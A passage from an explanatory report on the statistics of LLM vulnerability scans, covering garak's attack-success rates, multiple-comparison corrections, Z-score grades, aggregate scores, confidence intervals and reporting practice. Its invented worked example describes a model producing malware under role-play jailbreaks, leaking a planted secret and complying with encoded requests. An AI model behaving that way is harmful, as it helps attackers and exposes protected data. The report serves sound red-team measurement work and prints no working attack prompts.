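If the true ASR is *r*, the chance of no hits in *n* independent responses is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%:

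upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*).

For 500 responses, this gives the bound of about 0.6% mentioned earlier. Dividing 3 by the number of responses gives nearly the same answer. An attacker with a 0.6% chance of success per attempt would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so a scan report can show no hits for an attack that is still usable.

The upper bound for a single pair is too low to support a claim about the whole scan. If all 200 pairs had a true ASR of 0.6%, about ten of them would show no hits by chance. The Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05 ÷ 200 so that the bounds on all 200 pairs hold at once with 95% confidence. This raises the bound for a pair with no hits to about 1.6%, just below the 2% tolerance.

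A detector that misses failures weakens the bound further. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a true failure rate of 1.2% produces hits at a rate of only 0.6%, so the tester has to divide the bound by the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Bound for one pair | Bound if all 200 must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 3.3% |

With a detector sensitivity of 0.7, the tester can no longer say that every pair without hits is within tolerance. One of the judges that Eiras and colleagues tested missed half the harmful responses. False positives don't matter here, because they could only have added hits.

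Repeated prompts also raise the bounds. If 500 responses carry only as much information as 119 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the bounds with a perfect detector are roughly 2.5% for one pair and 6.7% for all 200.

### When a correction is still needed

A claim that a failure exists needs only a confirmed example, even if the next 20 attempts fail.

A claim about a rate needs a second run, with a correction for the number of pairs tested in it. The tester can skip that correction if the second run covers only one pair, chosen in advance for a specific decision. Publishing every pair that passes an uncorrected second run is riskier, because the share of false findings could be 4% or 31%, depending on how many real problems the model has.

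To retest a difference between two models, the tester has to run both again with the same prompts, settings and number of attempts. If the second run tests the ten largest differences from the first scan, the tester has to correct for ten comparisons.

A scan can't be repeated if the company replaces the hosted model or suspends the tester's account, or if a published scan covered a version that is no longer available. The first scan is then the only evidence, and claims about rates need a correction that counts every pair that could have been reported as a finding. Rereading the saved responses can still remove detector errors, but not the chance error from having only 500 responses per pair.

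## What the report should state, and what a headline score hides

A reader can judge a correction only if the report says how many probe and detector pairs it covered. Busy readers may miss that number, because scanners also produce grades and overall scores that are quicker to read. garak's developers publish how garak calculates its grades and scores, so readers can work out how an ordinary model would score.

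### Grades that rank a model against others

garak reports two results for each pair. One is the pass rate, which is one minus the ASR. The other is a Z-score, which compares that pass rate with those of a reference set of recent models:

Z-score = (target's pass rate − reference models' mean pass rate) ÷ standard deviation of the reference models' pass rates.

If the reference models pass 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a target that passes 80% of the time has a Z-score of −2.

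According to garak's *Calibration*, the reference set covers small, medium and large models, with no more than two from any provider. The developers prefer models with downloadable weights because they are the easiest to test. A closed commercial model's Z-score may therefore compare it with mostly open models.

garak then converts both results into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A pass rate below 40% gets a 1 or a 2. For Z-scores, garak assumes that the bottom 15% of models are terrible, the middle 10% average and the top 15% great.

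With these boundaries, even an average model will get many bad grades. A model that is neither better nor worse than the others overall has a 15% chance of landing in the bottom 15% on any given pair, so over 200 pairs it can expect 200 × 0.15 = 30 "terrible" grades. The garak documentation on probe tiers also has a looser category, which counts a Z-score as low if it is below −0.125. About 45% of models score below that, so the same model would have about 90 low scores.

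Most of these grades aren't false findings in the earlier sense, but it is a mistake to read them as measures of danger, because they only rank models against each other. Some models have to be in the bottom 15%, and collecting more responses wouldn't move them out of it.

Chance produces more bad grades when the reference models have similar pass rates. Suppose they pass 98% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of one point. On a normal curve, the bottom 15% starts about 1.04 standard deviations below the mean, so a pair with 500 responses falls into the bottom 15% at 16 hits. A model whose true pass rate is 98%, the same as the reference average, will reach 16 hits and get the worst grade in 4.7% of scans.

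Z-scores have an advantage over raw rates when detectors make mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses from every model, the reference mean falls along with the target's pass rate, and the Z-score barely changes. But this works only if the detector's error rate is the same for every model. Beyer and colleagues compared two judges and found that the gap between them varied by up to 24% across models.

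Garak gives a group of pairs the lowest grade in the group because, as its documentation rightly notes, other methods could obscure important failures. If nine pairs have a grade of 5 and one has a 1, the average is 4.6, which looks excellent, but the minimum is 1, which will lead someone to investigate.

The cost is that larger groups look worse. If the pairs are independent, the chance that a typical model gets at least one "terrible" Z-score in a group is 1 − 0.85^*m*, where *m* is the number of pairs:

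| Pairs in the group | Chance of at least one "terrible" grade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 96% |

A group with 20 pairs will therefore usually get a worse grade than a group with one, even if the model is equally good at both. Splitting one probe into several can lower the group's grade even if the model hasn't changed.

### One score for the whole scan

garak can also reduce an entire scan to one number between 1.0 and 5.0. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* (TBSA) describes the calculation:

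1. Give each pair a grade for its pass rate and another for its Z-score, and keep the lower of the two.
2. Sort the pairs into tiers by the importance of their probes. Only Tier 1 and Tier 2 count.
3. Take the harmonic mean of the grades in each tier, which is the number of pairs divided by the sum of 1 ÷ grade.
4. Average the two results, giving Tier 1 twice the weight of Tier 2, and round to one decimal place.

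The first step matters because the two grades can disagree. If the reference models pass 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a target that passes 35% of the time has a Z-score of +1.5. That is among the best scores, but the target still fails 65% of attempts, which the pass-rate grade shows. A target can also pass 98% of the time and still get the worst Z-score grade because all the reference models passed nearly 100%.

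Tier 1 generally includes probes such as the "DAN" jailbreaks, and Tier 2 includes malware generation. Encoding probes are generally in Tier 3, so a model could fail all of them without changing its TBSA.

A harmonic mean gives low grades more influence than an ordinary average does, but one bad pair lowers it less as the number of pairs in the tier grows. With ten pairs in Tier 1, nine graded 5 and one graded 1, the harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (9/5 + 1), or 3.6. With 40 pairs, 39 graded 5 and one graded 1, it is 40 ÷ (39/5 + 1), or 4.5. If every Tier 2 pair is graded 5, the 40-pair model's TBSA is 4.7. A model with 16 of its 40 Tier 1 pairs graded 4 and the rest graded 5 has the same TBSA, although it has no bad pairs and a security team would want to treat the two models very differently.

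The score is also lower than most readers would expect. The grade boundaries imply that a typical model's Z-scores get a grade of 1 on 15% of pairs, 2 on 30%, 3 on 10%, 4 on 30% and 5 on 15%. The ordinary average of these grades is 3, but their harmonic mean is about 2.3. The pass-rate grades can only lower it, so a typical model would have a TBSA of 2.3 or less out of 5.

This is partly deliberate, since garak's developers wanted uneven models to score lower. But sampling error also makes grades uneven. A model that truly matched the reference mean on every pair should get a Z-score grade of 3 on each, but sampling error in a small scan would scatter those grades and pull its TBSA below 3. Two scans of the same model with different numbers of responses could therefore give different scores.

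garak is frank about these limits. The documentation advises users to compare TBSA scores only between scans with the same version and configuration of garak, and the tool prints a checksum to help them check. It expects scores to get worse as new versions come out. It also tells users never to let the score stand in for the full results, because doing so is itself a security risk.

### Intervals for one pair and for 200

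A confidence interval is harder to misread than a grade because it shows how uncertain a result from a small sample is. But garak calculates 95% bootstrap intervals from as few as 30 responses, below the evalstats paper's minimum of 100.

Pairs with few hits show the problem clearly. If a pair has no hits in 40 responses, every bootstrap resample also has none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends for a single yes-or-no rate in small evaluations, avoids this. It contains every true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate being tried. For an observed ASR of *p* in *n* responses, its two ends are

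(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Hits | Simple bootstrap interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 2 in 40 | 0% to 12.5% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 10 in 500 | 0.8% to 3.4% | 1.1% to 3.6% |

With 500 independent responses the choice hardly matters. With 40, the bootstrap makes a clean result look like proof of safety.

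The Wilson formula also treats responses as independent, so its intervals are too narrow when a scan sends each prompt five times. The evalstats package includes a version for repeated runs, but the paper leaves its validation to later work. A simple alternative is to count prompts instead of responses. If 4 of 100 prompts produced at least one hit in five tries, the Wilson interval for that share is 1.6% to 9.8%. The report should label this result as hit@5, not ASR.

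Each of these intervals has a 95% chance of containing its true rate, but the chance that all 200 do is lower. On average, about ten will miss the true rate, as with 200 tests at the 0.05 level.

For all 200 intervals to contain their true rates at once with 95% confidence, each interval has to be wider. The Šidák method, which the evalstats paper recommends for a family of comparisons, raises the confidence level of each interval to 0.95^(1 ÷ 200), or about 99.97%. This raises *z* in the Wilson formula to 3.66, and the interval for 10 hits in 500 widens from 1.1–3.6% to 0.7–5.8%.

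A report can include ordinary 95% intervals for readers who care about only one pair, chosen beforehand, but it shouldn't use them to support the most striking result. If all 200 pairs have a true ASR of 2%, the Wilson interval around the highest one will almost always lie entirely above 2%, because of the winner's curse.

Comparing two intervals by eye is also unreliable. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. According to the post, a second model with 87 correct answers might not be better, because the intervals overlap.

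That caution is sensible, but two models can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and the first gets 70 right and the second gets 80. Their Wilson intervals are 60% to 78% and 71% to 87%, which overlap. If only the first model got 12 of the questions wrong and only the second got another 2 wrong, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.013. A report that compares models should therefore give an interval or a test for the difference itself.

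### What to include

A good scan report lets a reader recalculate the results under different assumptions. That takes the following information:

- Every pair that ran, including those that passed.
- Errors and responses that no detector could score. garak calls unscoreable outputs "nones" and leaves them out of the total. If a pair has 8 hits in 380 scored responses and another 120 were unscoreable, its ASR is 2.1%, but the true share of hits could be anywhere from 1.6% to 25.6% of the 500.
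- The number of hits and the number of scored responses, as well as the percentage. One hit in 20 and 25 in 500 are both 5%.
- The number of prompts, the number of responses to each, and how many prompts produced a hit. These show how far the responses depend on each other.
- The exact version of the model, the company serving it, the scanner version, the system prompt, the temperature, the detector cut-offs and the random seeds. If the model's safeguards were switched off, the report should mention it.
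- Each detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, with the number of human labels behind them and the models that produced the labelled responses. If nobody has measured them, the report should say so.
- The tolerance, the family of tests and the correction.
- Both raw and adjusted p-values. A reader who cares about only five pairs, and chose them without looking at the results, can apply a milder correction to the raw values.
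- Which findings somebody confirmed, and whether by reading responses, running a program or collecting new responses.
- Anything the tester chose after seeing results, such as a detector, a cut-off or the decision to stop collecting data.

The last item is the easiest to leave out, because a finished report doesn't show it. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. It also tells them to adjust settings on one set of test items and report results from another. It describes failure to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

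The same document calls for evaluators to keep full logs of both the model's outputs and the judge's verdicts. A later reader with a better detector could then use the saved outputs to rescore the whole scan without access to the original model.

ISED recommends keeping details that would help someone misuse a model out of public reports and sharing them with the developer or trusted government bodies instead. A public scan report can leave out working jailbreak prompts and still give the number of prompts, hits and confirmed failures. It should also disclose any relationship between the tester and the developer, because a developer scanning its own model has a reason to prefer the settings that produce the fewest hits.

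### A worked example

Here are four pairs from an invented scan of 200 probe and detector pairs. Before the scan, the tester set a tolerance of 2% and chose Holm's correction for all 200 pairs. Each pair had 500 prompts and one response per prompt, so the responses are independent if the prompts are. None of the other 196 pairs had an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less.

| | Role-play malware | Planted secret | Insults | Encoded requests |
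|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscoreable responses | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Hits | 25 of 500 | 1 of 380 | 25 of 500 | 18 of 500 |
| ASR | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| Separate 95% interval | 3.4% to 7.3% | 0.05% to 1.5% | 3.4% to 7.3% | 2.3% to 5.6% |
| Raw p-value | 0.0000375 | above 0.99 | 0.0000375 | 0.013 |
| Adjusted p-value | 0.0075 | 1 | 0.0075 | 1 |
| Detector | LLM judge | Exact text match | Keyword list | LLM judge |
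| Sensitivity | 90% | 100% for exact copies | Not measured | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | Practically zero | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Real failures among the hits, after reading | 24 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Real failures in a new run | 63 of 1,250 | No new run | No new run | 24 of 1,250 |

The malware and insult pairs have the same statistics in every row above the one for detectors. People who read the responses found that the insult detector had flagged ones in which the model quoted an offensive word while declining to use it. The pair's adjusted p-value of 0.0075 is correct for detector hits, but it doesn't measure whether the model produced insults.

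Fifteen of the hits on encoded requests were real, so the model can comply with such requests. But the scan hasn't shown that the failure rate is above 2%, because the adjusted p-value is 1 and the new run found a rate of 1.9%. The pair's interval starts at 2.3% when calculated separately, but at 1.6% when widened to cover all 200 pairs.

The planted secret test has the lowest ASR but arguably one of the more useful findings. The secret is a random string that nobody could have guessed, so one hit proves that an attacker extracted it. The report still needs to explain the 120 unscoreable responses, because the interval covers only the 380 that the detector could score.

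A sound summary of the four pairs could read:

> We tested 200 probe and detector pairs against a 2% tolerance and confirmed that one failure rate exceeds it. In a new run, the model produced malware in response to 63 of 1,250 role-play prompts (5.0%, 95% interval 4.0% to 6.4%). It also leaked a planted secret once and complied with some encoded requests, but we did not show that either rate exceeds 2%.

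An unsound one could read:

> The scan found four critical vulnerabilities, with success rates of up to 5%, and showed that the model is safe against the other 196 attacks.

The count of four includes a pair with no real failures. The table doesn't measure severity, so it doesn't support the word "critical". The claim about the other 196 pairs is the most dangerous, because a pair can miss the threshold even when its true ASR is well above 2%. Replacing the sentence with a TBSA of 4.7 would remove these particular errors, but it would also remove all the information in the sentence.

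### What official guidance asks for

Current guidance supports most of the checklist, but it was written for evaluations of what a model can do. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a public draft, AI 800-2, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft calls for evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

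Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the NIST draft separates two sources of chance error: variation in the model's answers to one question (as in five responses to one prompt) and the choice of questions (as in five different prompts). The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts.

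The Princeton researchers, who had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, asked NIST to recommend reporting how much results vary between runs, how severe the failures are and what the worst outcomes look like. They don't discuss multiple comparisons, although the problem is greatest when a report picks out the worst of many noisy results.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that NIST's centre for AI evaluation has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre's newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The draft covers uplift, the extra help an AI system gives people with a task, which a vulnerability scan doesn't measure.

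The Canadian post is more direct about uncertainty. ISED proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also asks evaluators to disclose the prompt and version of any LLM judge, and how far people checked its verdicts, because a judge that counts refusals can skew the results in one direction. The post doesn't cover multiple comparisons, so a tester could follow all of its advice on intervals, report 200 of them at 95% confidence, and still expect about ten to miss the true value.

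The international network's guidance likewise recommends reporting standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, and comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Red-team testing and the interpretation of results are outside its scope. Its statistical advice covers sample size, repeated trials and intervals, but not correction for many tests. It also suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment, but a scanner that uses them will report the pairs that look worst by chance unless it corrects for the number of pairs.

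The guidance is still worth following, since most published evaluations fall well short of it. The evalstats paper cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. It also says that two popular industry tools, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, gave no measure of uncertainty when the paper was written. Garak's intervals are unusually good practice by comparison, even with their flaws.

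Missing settings are common too. *EvalCards* (2025) found that recent model releases often gave benchmark names and scores without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It also cites several earlier studies showing that readers often can't trust published results without first reconstructing undocumented choices. This evidence comes from benchmarks, and reports on vulnerability scans could be better or worse.

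### Findings that leave the scan behind

A finding can lose its context even if the original report was complete. garak's *Reporting hits* encourages users to send findings to AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, and garak includes a program that builds the submission automatically. AVID also has its own tools for importing garak scans.

AVID keeps two kinds of record, which match the earlier distinction between a failure case and a failure mode. According to AVID's *Database*, a "report" describes one concrete occurrence with evidence, and a "vulnerability" describes a failure that recurs. A single confirmed hit is therefore enough for a report, but a vulnerability needs evidence that the failure happens again.

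AVID's *auxiliary classes* lists the main fields in these records. A report can include measurements and the method used to judge whether each was risky enough, either a fixed threshold or a statistical test. None of the listed fields records how many tests the scan ran or whether the tester corrected for them. The insult pair from the example could therefore enter the database as a failure found by a statistical test, with no mention of the other 199 pairs.

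The references field accepts free text, so a tester can add the context by hand. For the malware pair, one line would be enough: "One of 200 pairs tested; Holm-adjusted p = 0.0075; 24 of 25 hits confirmed by readers; 63 failures in 1,250 new responses."
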